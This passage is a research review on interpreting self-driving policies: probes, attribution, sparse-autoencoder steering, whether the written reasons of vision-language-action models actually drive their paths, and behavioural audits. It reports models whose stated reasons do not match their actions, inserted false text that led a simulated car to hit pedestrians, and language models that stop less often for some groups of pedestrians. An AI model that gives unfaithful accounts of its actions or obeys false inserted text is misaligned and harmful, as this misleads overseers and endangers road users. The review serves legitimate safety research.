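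*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) describes a similar method for robots, which pushes a policy's internal activity along directions that separate successful attempts from failed ones. When steered attempts succeeded, the activity stayed close to that of normal successes. When they failed, the shift was partial or faded. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that earlier methods that applied a constant push made robots worse at their tasks. If a car drives badly after an intervention, then, that doesn't necessarily mean it has lost the signal the researchers meant to change.

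*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of test to three driving models. One learned by imitation, one by reinforcement learning, and the third predicts the paths of several vehicles at once. The researchers trained probes to read where another vehicle would be one to four seconds later, on a grid of squares 12.5 metres wide. They also trained probes on the raw input to see what the network had added.

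Next, they changed the network's internal prediction for one vehicle, for example to have it cross the car's path. They then used a probe on a later layer to read the car's own plan. The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation model, 37 of 58 for the reinforcement learning model and 40 of 64 for the third model. When the intervention called for it, the imitation model usually changed its route (20 of 23 cases) but rarely sped up (4 of 15).

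This is evidence that the networks use predictions about other vehicles. It is weaker than a test on the road, because the experiment used a second probe to read the plan and the car didn't steer or brake. The predictions also came late, since the signal for the vehicle the car was about to hit became clear only in the last second before a simulated collision.

Jeon and colleagues also removed other vehicles from the scene and found that the policies left the road more often and made worse progress. Driving should have become easier if the policies had used other vehicles only as obstacles. The policies seem to have relied on traffic in some other way, perhaps as a sign of where the road goes. Training on more data reduced the effect.

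### Attribution and the wrong reasons

Mistakes of this kind are called causal confusion, a term de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine introduced for imitation learning in 2019. In their example, a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that sees the light can match the recordings by braking when the light is on, but on the road the light stays off until the car brakes, so the network has no cue to start. Later work found a similar shortcut in the car's own motion. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model that knows only how the car has just been moving can score well on open-loop tests, which compare a planned path with a recording and never let the car drive the path.

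Attribution may help catch such shortcuts, but some methods can mislead. Attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output, often as a heat map (a saliency map) laid over the camera image. A map that highlights the dashboard light suggests that the network is relying on it. But Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that some methods produced nearly the same map after the researchers replaced the network's trained weights with random ones. Such a map may highlight a cyclist because cyclists have sharp outlines, whatever the network has learned.

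Some researchers have changed the networks to make them easier to read. In *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025) added a term to the training loss that pushes a network's internal maps to respond to different, small areas of the image. The resulting policy also committed fewer infractions in simulation. These maps are easier to read, but someone still has to test whether the highlighted areas affect the driving.

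Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, built that test into the method. They divide the images from six cameras into small regions and look for a set of regions S that scores highly on

F(S) = −a · ‖ŷ(S) − ŷ‖ + b · ‖ŷ(rest) − ŷ‖

ŷ is the planner's path given the full images, ŷ(S) is its path given only S, and ŷ(rest) is its path given everything except S. The constants a and b set the balance between the terms. A good set reproduces the path on its own, and removing it changes the path a lot. To save time, the search ranks large groups of regions first and then the regions within each group.

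The researchers then measured how concentrated the attribution was, using its spread over all the images, its spread within each camera's view and its balance between cameras. They expected a planner that relies on one small area to be easier to disrupt. Across three planners and 150 recorded scenes, the three measures together predicted whether the planned path would overlap with another object with a ROC-AUC of about 0.77. Simple scene facts, such as the number of visible objects, gave only 0.55 to 0.64. The ROC-AUC for the three measures barely changed on held-out scenes, but fell to 0.67 with an older attribution method called RISE.

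These warnings are about the planner, much like SRP's. The three measures don't depend on what the important regions contain, so their values could be the same whether a planner concentrates on a child or a billboard. The full maps show what those regions contain, but each takes between three and 21 minutes to compute, which is too slow for a warning in a moving car. The collisions were also open-loop, since no car drove the planned paths.

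Blanking out part of an image can itself confuse a network that has never seen a blank patch. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) proposes comparing the effect of deleting a pedestrian from the input with the effect of changing the lighting across the whole image. A policy that uses the pedestrian should change its path much more after the deletion, since the lighting shouldn't matter.

### Sparse autoencoders and steering

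A probe can find only what researchers thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder starts without any labels. It rewrites a network's internal activity x as a combination of a few items from a learned dictionary:

x ≈ D · z

D is the dictionary and z is a list of feature strengths. Training makes D · z match x as closely as possible while keeping nearly all of the strengths at zero. People then look at the scenes in which a feature is strongest and name it, for example "car ahead". In a concept layer, by contrast, people choose the names before training.

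A name chosen in this way is a guess. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes the usual check, called steering, in which researchers hold a feature at a high value while the model runs. The name passes the check if the output changes to match it. According to Jeon and colleagues, Tas and Wagner (2025) explored sparse autoencoders for interpreting or controlling a car's motion.

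In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) combined a sparse autoencoder with attribution in a planner called GTRS. For each of many candidate paths, GTRS predicts separate scores for criteria such as progress, avoiding collisions and obeying traffic lights. They placed an autoencoder with 256 features just before the scoring step and traced which features affected which score.

In one scene, a feature for yellow road markings at left turns was highly active but counted against the straight path the planner chose. The planner had detected a possible turn but scored the straight path higher. A probe would have detected the feature's activity but not whether it counted for or against the chosen path.

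Motzkus and Bernhard also found a clear candidate for causal confusion. When they set a feature for a close car ahead to its average value, the planner's score for obeying traffic lights changed. This is evidence that the planner uses the feature when scoring, not just that the information is present in the network. Cars often queue at red lights, so the two occur together in the training data, but the car ahead doesn't make the light red. The shortcut did little visible harm in the benchmark, since the planner obeyed traffic lights almost perfectly. A planner that relies on it might still do worse when it is first in line at a red light.

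The researchers then set three features to zero because one seemed to harm several scores and the other two were closely related to it. The planner's overall score on recorded traffic rose from 0.496 to 0.593. Inserting the autoencoder had earlier lowered the score from 0.524 to 0.496, so the gain over the original planner was 0.069. The score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 0.918 to 0.972 and the score for staying on the road rose from 0.746 to 0.875, but the score for progress fell from 0.638 to 0.538.

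The edited planner made about a sixth less progress but took safer paths. An edit like this changes how a car trades speed against safety without anyone stating how much speed to give up for a given gain in safety. The published scores don't show whether pedestrians, other drivers or the car's own passengers gained most. The planner may also become more cautious whenever it loses information, so it would help to compare the result with removing three randomly chosen features.

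Gagvani and colleagues steered features in a simpler planner with one front camera. At the strongest setting, one feature increased braking by 0.7 standard deviations, and it did so in all 64 scenes they tried. Another moved the end of the planned path sideways by 0.4 standard deviations. Each was the best of several hundred features for its purpose, but they show that a single internal signal can change how hard a car brakes and where it drives.

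The researchers' most informative experiment compared what a feature responds to with how it affects braking. They edited camera images to turn a green light red, add a stop sign or add a pedestrian, and recorded which features changed. They then strengthened those features directly and measured braking. The effect on braking matched the response to the edited image in only 61% of cases, against about half by chance, and the correlation was 0.17. Some of the mismatch may come from poor edits, such as a pedestrian placed well away from the car's path. But many features that respond to a reason to stop apparently do little to make the car stop. A probe can't detect this gap between the information a network contains and the information it uses.

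### Why steering doesn't reveal a moral weight

Suppose steering showed that one unit of a "pedestrian ahead" feature adds twice as much braking as one unit of a "car ahead" feature. That ratio depends on units set by the autoencoder's training, so, as with the weights in CW-Net's score, it wouldn't mean that a pedestrian counts twice as much as a driver. If the pedestrian feature's units were half as large, the two effects would be equal and the car would drive exactly as before. Gagvani and colleagues adjust for each feature's usual variation, which makes the effects easier to compare, but that variation depends on what appears in the driving data, not on how badly anyone would be hurt.

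The car might also brake harder for pedestrians because they are more likely to step into the road, and a planner that weighed everyone's risk equally would do the same. To find how much weight the policy gives each person's risk, researchers would need internal signals that track that risk, which none of these studies identified. With them, a researcher could raise the signal for the cyclist's risk until the car moved towards the lorry, then raise the signal for the passenger's risk until it moved back. The two amounts would show how much of one person's risk the policy trades for another's, at least on that street.

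## Driving models that state their reasons

Some driving models write a sentence such as "slow down for the pedestrian entering the crosswalk" before they output a trajectory. Researchers call them vision-language-action models, or VLAs, because they take in images, write text and output an action. Anyone in the car can read the sentence, whereas interpreting a probe or a sparse autoencoder takes a specialist. But a reader can learn from the sentence how the car treats the pedestrian only if the sentence is faithful, meaning that it names what made the car slow down.

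Since late 2025, several research groups have tested this, mostly by changing the text or the scene and recording what happens to the path. Their results vary by model, and the groups partly disagree about the same model.

### From sentence to trajectory

NVIDIA's Alpamayo appears in most of these tests. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a language model that receives camera frames and the car's recent motion, then writes a short text, called a chain of causation, that gives a driving decision and its cause. A second network, the action expert, then plans about six seconds ahead. It starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, which a formula converts into positions on the road.

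At each step, the action expert looks up numbers that the language model stored while it processed the images, the car's motion and the text, so the text can influence the path. But the action expert could also plan a sensible path from the numbers for the images, without using the text.

AutoVLA has no separate action expert. Its language model continues the text with tokens that each stand for a short movement from a fixed list, according to *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026). The model produces the path the way it produces words, one token at a time, with each token depending on everything before it.

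ORION's language model answers three rounds of questions, about the scene, the important objects and the driving decision. The system then compresses the result into a planning token, which is a list of numbers. Another network generates the path from this token without receiving the words.

None of these designs forces the path to depend on what the text means. A VLA's planner always has a source of information about the scene besides the text, whereas the planner's score in the main version of CW-Net is computed only from the concept values.

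### The case for written reasons

NVIDIA argues that if a driving model writes text, people can read why the car chose a manoeuvre, software could check the text against the plan while the car is moving, and developers can score the text during training. It also reports that writing reasons improved driving. On difficult recorded scenes, a small model trained to write reasons came within 0.87 metres of the human driver's path on average, compared with 0.99 metres for a version that output only paths. Both figures use the best of six attempts. In simulation, the model that wrote reasons had 25% fewer close encounters with other road users.

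Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), another NVIDIA team, survey 171 papers in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*. They add that people can compare written reasons with traffic rules and show them to passengers. They also warn that the text can be a rationalisation after the fact, which looks like reasoning even though a separate planner produced the action.

Training a driving model to state its reasons could improve its driving even if its planner never uses those statements. For example, learning to name the cause of a manoeuvre could teach the network to detect pedestrians earlier, and the planner could use that improved detection.

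The training data also limits what the sentences can mean. NVIDIA built a collection of 700,000 video segments with written reasons. Human annotators or a language model such as GPT-5 first noted what might have influenced the driver. They could use only the two seconds of video before the decision, so that the driving model wouldn't learn to explain actions by events that hadn't happened yet. They then chose the driving decision from a fixed list, which includes "yield" and "in-lane nudge", and wrote a sentence stating the decision and its causes. Earlier collections were much looser and included causes such as "sunny weather".

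Nobody asked the drivers for their reasons, so an annotator could name the wrong one. If a driver slowed down to look for a house number while a pedestrian was standing at the kerb, the annotator would probably have given the pedestrian as the reason. Alpamayo learns to write reasons that an observer would find convincing, and in some of its training examples those were not the driver's real reasons.

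### Editing the text and measuring the path

Manalu and colleagues at KAIST tested the driving models Alpamayo-R1, its successor Alpamayo-1.5, AutoVLA and ORION. They let each model write its own text for a scene and recorded the path it produced. Then they replaced that text with an edited version, kept the images and random seed the same, and recorded the path again.

Two of the edits removed the content by deleting the text or replacing it with filler, such as rows of full stops. Three others changed the decision. One used a language model to rewrite it, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". Another used a template to negate it, so that an instruction to stop for a pedestrian became a statement that the path was clear. The last replaced it with a decision from a different scene.

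A network may react to any change of wording, even one that leaves the meaning alone. The researchers therefore subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

effect = d(edited text) − d(paraphrase)

Here d is the average distance between the new path and the original one. If a rewritten decision moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the effect is 0.6 metres. For scale, the researchers also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives each effect as a percentage of that camera effect, calculated from the published distances. DriveLM and PhysicalAI-AV are the two collections of scenes.

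| Model and scenes | Deleted | Filler | Rewritten | Negated | From another scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 17% | 10% | 1% | 4% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | −1% | 4% | 1% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 1% | 15% | 3% | 2% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 3% | 19% | 18% | 14% |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to missing or filler text than to text with a different meaning. Text that called for the opposite of ORION's plan changed its path no more than a paraphrase did. Both models always had text in that position during training, so missing or filler text may disrupt them simply because it is unfamiliar.

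Alpamayo-1.5 is the only model that responded clearly to all three changes of meaning, but deleting its text shifted its planned path no more than paraphrasing it did. The model can apparently plan much the same path without the text, though wrong text can still make it deviate from that path.

Manalu and colleagues conclude that the link between reasoning and driving is weak, but this depends heavily on what the effect is compared with. Blanking the cameras so that the model couldn't see the road moved Alpamayo-1.5's path by 3.28 metres on average. Rewriting the decision moved it by 0.64 metres, which is 19% as far but still a large distance in traffic. In the example of the cyclist and the lorry, a shift of thirty centimetres cut the cyclist's risk by two thirds.

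A small effect can be a good sign. If the cameras show a pedestrian and someone inserts the sentence "the path ahead is clear", a safe car should brake anyway. This test can't distinguish a model that rightly overrode a false sentence from a model that would have ignored a true sentence too.

It also can't separate the effect of the reason from the effect of the decision. All three changes of meaning give the model a different decision, and often a different reason too. None of them keeps "slow down" and changes only the cause, for instance from a pedestrian to a speed bump. The 14 to 19% therefore shows that Alpamayo-1.5 partly follows a written instruction, but not that its path depends on whom the instruction is meant to protect.

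### Left, right and a bend in the road

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether a model's unedited text matches the path it accompanies. They selected the scenes in which the text specified going left or right, and looked at which side the path ended on.

| Model and scenes | Path ended on the stated side | Gap between median left and right endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
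| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | not given |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

When tested against the endpoint of the car's path, Alpamayo's text appears no better than chance at indicating where the car will go. Curved roads can distort this result because they can move the endpoint much further than the manoeuvre does. Alpamayo gives positions relative to the car's starting position and heading, so a car that simply follows a left-hand bend ends up on the left.

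On a bend of radius R, a car that travels a distance s ends up sideways of its starting direction by about

s² / (2R)

At 36 km/h, a car covers 64 metres in 6.4 seconds. On a gentle left-hand bend with a radius of 500 metres, it ends up 4.1 metres to the left. If the model's text was "nudge right" and the car moved half a metre to the right within its lane, it still ends up 3.6 metres to the left, which the test counts as a contradiction. At this speed, any left-hand bend with a radius under about four kilometres shifts the car left by more than a half-metre nudge shifts it right, and many roads that look straight to a driver curve more than that.

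Alpamayo's list of decisions also defines an in-lane nudge as a temporary offset. A car that moves right to pass a parked van and then returns to the middle of its lane has done what the text described, but the endpoint of its path does not show the nudge.

Manalu and colleagues don't describe any correction for curvature. If bends to the left and right are equally common, agreement would be close to half even if Alpamayo carried out every nudge as stated. It would also be close to half if the text had nothing to do with the path, so the result of 71 of 155 is consistent with both possibilities.

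The gap between the medians is slightly better evidence, because left and right bends should largely cancel out. The medians are 0.01 metres apart, whereas they would be about a metre apart if every car held a half-metre nudge until the end. But they would also coincide if the cars nudged and then returned to their lanes. With roughly 75 scenes on each side, a few sharp bends could also shift either median by a metre.

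AutoVLA's endpoints are seven metres apart, so many of its scenes probably involve real turns, which are hard to mistake for bends in the road. But its good score doesn't show that the text steers the car, because AutoVLA receives a driving instruction as input. An instruction to turn left would lead to both a text about turning left and a path that goes left. This would explain why AutoVLA's text predicts its direction so well even though changing the text has little effect.

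A fairer test of Alpamayo would compare two paths planned for the same scene, one with "nudge left" in the text and one with "nudge right". Both paths follow the same road, so subtracting one from the other removes the effect of the road's bend. The study already produced such pairs by rewriting the decisions, but it reports only how far the paths moved, not in which direction.

### Erasing the object the text names

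In another test, the KAIST researchers took an object that the model had named as a reason, such as a stopped truck, and erased it from the camera images. They then ran the model again to get a new text and a new planned path. An image-editing program filled in the background and removed shadows and reflections, and the researchers discarded any scene in which traces remained. This left 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

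The new texts never treated the erased object as still present, which is good evidence that they depend on what the cameras show and aren't stock phrases. But some of the new paths didn't match the new texts. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left, while the path stayed almost the same. A bend in the road can't explain the mismatch, since both paths were on the same road. This case shows only that a mismatch can happen, because the study doesn't report how many there were.

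It also doesn't report how far the paths moved on average after an erasure, so readers can't tell how much the paths depended on the objects named in the texts.

### The decoupling hypothesis

Song, Huai and colleagues reached a stronger conclusion a year earlier in *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025). Their reasoning-planning decoupling hypothesis is that current training makes written reasoning a by-product, while the planner relies on shortcuts in the other inputs. They trained language models on about 50,000 recorded scenes, leaving out different inputs each time. The table shows driving scores out of 100 over three seconds. In the closed-loop test, the simulated car drives the planned path, but other road users don't react to it.

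| What the model had | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras, motion and route, written reasoning | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| The same without written reasoning | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Only motion and route | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Cameras and written reasoning, no motion or route | 54.6 | 79.2 |

The model in the third row had no cameras and could not detect pedestrians, yet it scored as well as the others. It had learned to continue whatever the car was already doing. Song and colleagues read this as proof of a shortcut, and they are surely right. But driving without cameras raised the share of plans that end in a collision only from 2.2% to 2.5%, so the test contains few moments in which seeing a pedestrian matters. A sentence about a pedestrian could therefore hardly improve the score, whether or not the planner uses it.

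Two of their other experiments are harder to dismiss. In one, they replaced the decision in the model's text with an incompatible one from another scene, and the open-loop score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39. Manalu and colleagues write that this team never edited a finished model's reasoning, but the current version of the team's paper includes this experiment. In the other, the team mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent motion, so that a move from the left looked like a move from the right. The path reversed direction, but the text still argued for the original, correct manoeuvre in every sample the team checked by hand.

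### One model, two verdicts

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber, 2026) tested ORION and both Alpamayo models in a driving simulator. The researchers first measured how often the intended speed in a model's text matched the speed it planned. ORION did best, matching 74% to 100% of the time depending on the scene and distance, while the Alpamayo models fell below 50% in several cases.

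The researchers then replaced ORION's text and found that the text affects its driving, but not through what the words mean, so its good score means very little. They took a text that ORION had written while braking and inserted it at every step of a drive on an empty road. It shortened the planned path in 82% of steps, by 0.44 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the word "depicts" repeated over and over shortened it by 0.85 metres. A human-written text telling ORION to accelerate made it brake.

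Alpamayo-1.5 behaved much more as a reader would expect. On the same empty road, text about a pedestrian shortened the path over the next two seconds by 0.35 metres, text about a car shortened it by 0.39 metres, and an instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. The effect builds up when the false text stays in place, and after 5.9 seconds a car with the pedestrian text had travelled 14.9 metres less than it otherwise would have.

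Nguyen and colleagues therefore call Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning strongly causal, while Manalu and colleagues describe the coupling as weak in the models they tested, including this one. Their measurements differ less than their conclusions. Both groups found that a false text moves a single plan by roughly half a metre, although they measured over different lengths of time. The KAIST group compared this effect with that of blanking the cameras, which changes the plan far more. The Uber group compared it with the normal variation between plans and let it accumulate over several seconds. A real car also makes a new plan many times a second, so a lasting error will build up there too.

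Uber's figures are probably too high for real streets. Alpamayo learned from real video, so it may get less information from simulated camera images, which would give the text more influence. Nguyen and colleagues describe the figures as upper bounds.

The researchers also put simulated obstacles in front of Alpamayo-1.5 while inserting a false statement that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. The car always stopped without the false text. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, but it never hit a stopped car. The researchers think this is because a car filling the lane dominates the image, while a pedestrian at the edge doesn't. If this holds outside the simulator, the safety of the people who take up the least space in the image depends most on the text being right.

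Faithful text therefore carries a risk, because it steers the car and a false sentence can cause a crash. Text that doesn't steer the car avoids this risk, but a reader learns nothing from it, even when it is true.

### Training the reason and the action to agree

NVIDIA tried to strengthen the link between the model's stated reasons and its driving with reinforcement learning. A program converts each planned path into simple manoeuvres, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and infers the intended manoeuvres from the model's text. The model gets a reward of 1 if the two match in both speed and direction, and 0 otherwise. A language model separately scores the text from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the reference sentence for that scene. NVIDIA reports that consistency between text and action rose by 37%.

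The released Alpamayo-R1 didn't go through this stage, but Alpamayo-1.5 did, and it responds more to changes of meaning. The Uber group found effects three to five times weaker in R1 than in Alpamayo-1.5. It is less certain that the reward caused this difference. Manalu and colleagues write that the two models differ only in this last stage of training, but Nguyen and colleagues write that Alpamayo-1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data.

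Reinforcement learning did not strengthen the link between the text and the path in Song and colleagues' models. The results don't really conflict, because Song's team based its rewards on position, speed and the format of the answer, and none of the rewards depended on whether the text and the path agreed.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, checked more than whether the path matches the decision. Their driving models write a description of the scene, a justification and a decision. The researchers trained a small vision-language model called Pinocchio as a critic to check five links, including whether the description fits the image, whether the justification follows from the description, and whether the path matches both the decision and the justification. They then trained a driving model with rewards for passing these checks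 and for staying close to the human driver's path.

On about 20,000 German scenes, 61% of answers passed all five checks, compared with 43% for a model rewarded only for its path. The average distance from the human path grew from 4.17 to 4.32 metres. Google's Gemini supplied the labels used to train Pinocchio and also judged the final results, so some of the gain may be specific to how Gemini judges consistency.

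The researchers also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes, to see whether both the text and the path would respond. They report that their model did 1.6 times as well as Alpamayo-1.5. Their model responded properly in 7.6% of scenes (about five) and Alpamayo in 4.6% (about three). A difference of two scenes is too small to show that the training helped.

Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is necessary for faithfulness, but that a model could pass all five checks without using its stated reasons to choose its path. NVIDIA's reward has the same limit, because training for agreement can make the text describe the path more accurately without making the text cause the path. Alpamayo-1.5's results suggest that such training may sometimes do both.

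### What "slowing for the pedestrian" can establish

If Alpamayo writes that it is slowing for a pedestrian, it has most likely detected one, since its text changed when researchers erased the object it named. The sentence is also some evidence that the car will slow down. In *Say the Same, Act Differently*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a separate language model predict, from Alpamayo's text alone, whether the car planned to come to a stop in each of 1,181 clips. It was right in 84% of them, a modest improvement on the 75.5% it would have scored by predicting "no stop" every time.

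The sentences are also very general. The 1,181 clips had only 258 different texts, and 37% of the clips had a text that also appeared with the opposite outcome. The most common text was "Keep distance to the lead vehicle since it is directly ahead in our lane". It accompanied 245 plans, in which the car travelled from 10 to 208 metres in 6.4 seconds, or from about walking pace to motorway speed. Feng and colleagues also showed that altered camera images can change the path without changing a word of the text.

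The weight a car gives to a pedestrian depends on quantities that these sentences leave out. Suppose two cars approach a crossing at 50 km/h and both output "slowing for the pedestrian". One slows to 40 km/h and the other to 20. Both sentences can be faithful, because each car brakes for the pedestrian. Yet if the pedestrian steps out, the first car reaches them with four times as much kinetic energy per kilogram as the second. The sentence omits how much the car slowed, how much delay it accepted, and how much risk it placed on its passengers by braking in front of a lorry.

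Longer explanations wouldn't necessarily fix this. A model could learn to write "I accept two seconds of delay to halve the pedestrian's risk", but researchers would still have to test whether those numbers affected the path it chose. In the Munich planner, by contrast, the weight on each kind of risk is part of the calculation that chooses the path.

ORION mentioned a pedestrian standing in its lane 10 to 20 metres ahead only 25% of the time, but it mentioned a stopped car every time. The meaning of ORION's text barely affects its driving, so these omissions don't show that it gives pedestrians little weight. In the test with added hazards, the model trained with Pinocchio changed its path in about 21 scenes but its text in only about 12, so in at least nine scenes it reacted to a danger without giving it as a reason.

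A mismatch between a model's stated plan and its path is more useful to an inspector than a match. In one of the scenes with an added cyclist, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would yield and then steered without slowing down. A program that compares the text with the path could flag this before the car reached the cyclist, and engineers could later find out which of the two was wrong. But the program would miss a car that writes "keep lane", keeps its lane and passes the cyclist far too closely.

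## Inferring a policy's priorities from its behaviour

An auditor can test a driving policy without access to its network. The auditor runs the policy on a scene, then changes one thing, such as who is crossing or how wide a gap is, and runs it again to compare the two trajectories. The test works on both hand-written and learned policies, and it doesn't rely on any explanation the policy generates. It shows what the car does, but different priorities can produce the same behaviour.

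### Changing one thing in the scene

Almost any edit to an image moves a network's planned path a little, so the auditor has to decide how much movement counts as a response. *Beyond the Leaderboard*, which compares deleting a pedestrian with changing the lighting, defines a response unusually carefully.

The researchers deleted pedestrians from recorded street scenes, using one program to trace the pedestrian's outline and another to fill the hole with background. They also darkened images to look like night. To check the edits, they used a separate object detector, which found the pedestrian in all the original images, 8.5% of the images after deletion and 89.9% of the darkened images. They then ran six published policies on each version and compared the planned paths over 2.5 seconds.

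A response counted as avoidance only if the pedestrian's presence moved the path by at least half a metre and gave the pedestrian at least half a metre more room on average. Where there was a darkened version of the scene, the path also had to move further than it did when only the lighting changed. Lighting isn't a perfect control, because a careful driver might slow down at night, but three of the six policies planned to drive faster in the dark.

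In most of the recorded scenes the car was standing still and had nothing to avoid, so the researchers ran the scenes again with the policies' speed input set to 4 or 8 metres per second. This produced 787 cases in which the path planned without the pedestrian in view came within a metre of where the pedestrian would be. With the pedestrian in view, the policies avoided the pedestrian in 15 of these cases, or 1.9%.

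Performance on a road may be better than that figure suggests. No car drove the planned paths, and a policy that receives several camera frames may behave oddly if the frames show a stationary view while the speed input is 8 metres per second.

The audit shows more convincingly why a good safety record can mislead. DiffusionDrive rarely came close to a pedestrian, mainly because it planned to travel half as far as the human driver had. SimLingo, a policy trained in simulation, responded to pedestrians more often than the other five policies combined, but it moved towards them in 32 scenes and away in only 13. An auditor who measured only how much the path changed would have ranked SimLingo the most attentive.

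### Changing who is crossing

The same method can test whether a pedestrian's identity affects the decision. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this in general-purpose language models, which some researchers want to use for driving decisions. There was reason to expect bias, because US studies have found that Black pedestrians wait about 30% longer than white pedestrians for drivers to yield.

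One study tested four models on text descriptions of 3,157 real scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross. Any mention of gender was removed from the descriptions, and personal details were then added one at a time. Each model had to decide whether the car should stop. Qwen-3 stopped in 92% of scenes when the text gave no gender, but in only 61% when it described the pedestrian as female. The other three models stopped almost every time for most groups.

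Qwen-3 stopped for only 10% of pedestrians described as paralysed. Yoldas and colleagues see the disability results as consistent with discrimination in society, and they may be right. But the model may instead have predicted that a paralysed person wouldn't step into the road. That would be a bad prediction, which is a different fault from giving the person's safety less weight.

Their test of models that process images deals with this problem more directly by keeping only the scenes in which the model has answered that the pedestrian intends to cross and that the car needs to stop. Even then, the typical stopping rate was between 1% and 30%, depending on the model. We can't learn much from models this inconsistent about how a trained driving policy would treat the same people.

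### Inferring the cyclist's weight

Predictions and priorities are just as hard to separate in the invented choice between passing a cyclist closely and swinging out towards oncoming traffic. Suppose the car minimises total risk but multiplies the cyclist's risk by an unknown weight w. With the original figures, it swings out if

0.0004·w + 0.0012 < 0.0016·w + 0.00003

The left side is the penalty for swinging out, and the right side is the penalty for keeping the lane. If an auditor sees the car swing out, w must be above about 0.98.

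The auditor can find an upper limit on w by making the oncoming traffic more dangerous. Suppose the probability of hitting an oncoming vehicle rises from 0.002 to 0.003 and the car now keeps its lane. Swinging out would then pose a risk of 0.0018 to everyone except the cyclist, so w must be below about 1.48. Testing more scenes would narrow the range.

This reasoning uses the auditor's probabilities, but the car acts on its own estimates. If the car put the probability of hitting the cyclist while staying in the lane at 0.004 instead of 0.002, swinging out in the first scene would imply only that w is above about 0.42, and keeping the lane in the second would imply that w is below about 0.63.

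| Cyclist's collision probability in the lane, as the car estimates it | Range of w that fits both choices |
|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.98 to 1.48 |
| 0.004 | 0.42 to 0.63 |

The same two manoeuvres therefore fit both a car that gives the cyclist's risk slightly more weight than anyone else's and a car that gives it about half the weight but overestimates the danger. If a software update corrected the second car's estimate, that car would start keeping its lane and passing the cyclist closely, even though nobody had changed w.

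Observing more scenes won't always show which of the two explanations is correct. If the car overestimates every cyclist's collision probability by the same factor k, its choices in every scene depend only on the product w·k. A w of 1 with accurate estimates therefore produces exactly the same driving as a w of 0.5 with doubled estimates.

### Why behaviour doesn't determine a reward

The general form of this inference, from behaviour to a reward, is inverse reinforcement learning, the method behind Motional's original planner. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal. Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the condition for a reward that depends only on the current state. For every state s and every alternative action a, the policy's chosen action a* must satisfy

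Σ P(s′ | s, a*) · V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

P is the probability that an action leads to the next state s′, and V(s′) is the policy's expected total reward from that state onward. Each sum runs over all possible next states.

A reward of zero everywhere meets this condition because both sides are then zero. Every way of driving is optimal under that reward, including driving into the cyclist. Other rewards that meet the condition still meet it when doubled or increased by a constant, which is harmless because the order of preferences stays the same. But rewards that differ in more important ways can also fit the same behaviour.

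Engineers may not need to recover the reward that human drivers follow. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that a policy can perform nearly as well as an expert, measured by the expert's own reward, even if the method never recovers that reward. A planner trained this way could therefore drive well even if its learned reward was a misleading guide to what the human drivers cared about.

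Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that behaviour is optimal, and the problem gets worse. They treat a policy π as the product of a reward R and a planner p:

p(R) = π

The planner is whatever turns a reward into behaviour, including any biases, limited foresight and false beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward can fit any policy, because one can choose a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward is.

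Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a car's behaviour isn't enough to identify its priorities, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. A car that drives safely around cyclists might be trying to protect them and be good at it, or it might be trying to injure them but always choose the action that serves this aim worst. The second explanation reverses both the reward (what the car wants) and the planner (how it chooses actions), so it is about as simple as the first and predicts the same driving on every street. To rule it out, an observer needs what they call normative assumptions about what the car wants or how it makes mistakes, and observation alone can't supply these.

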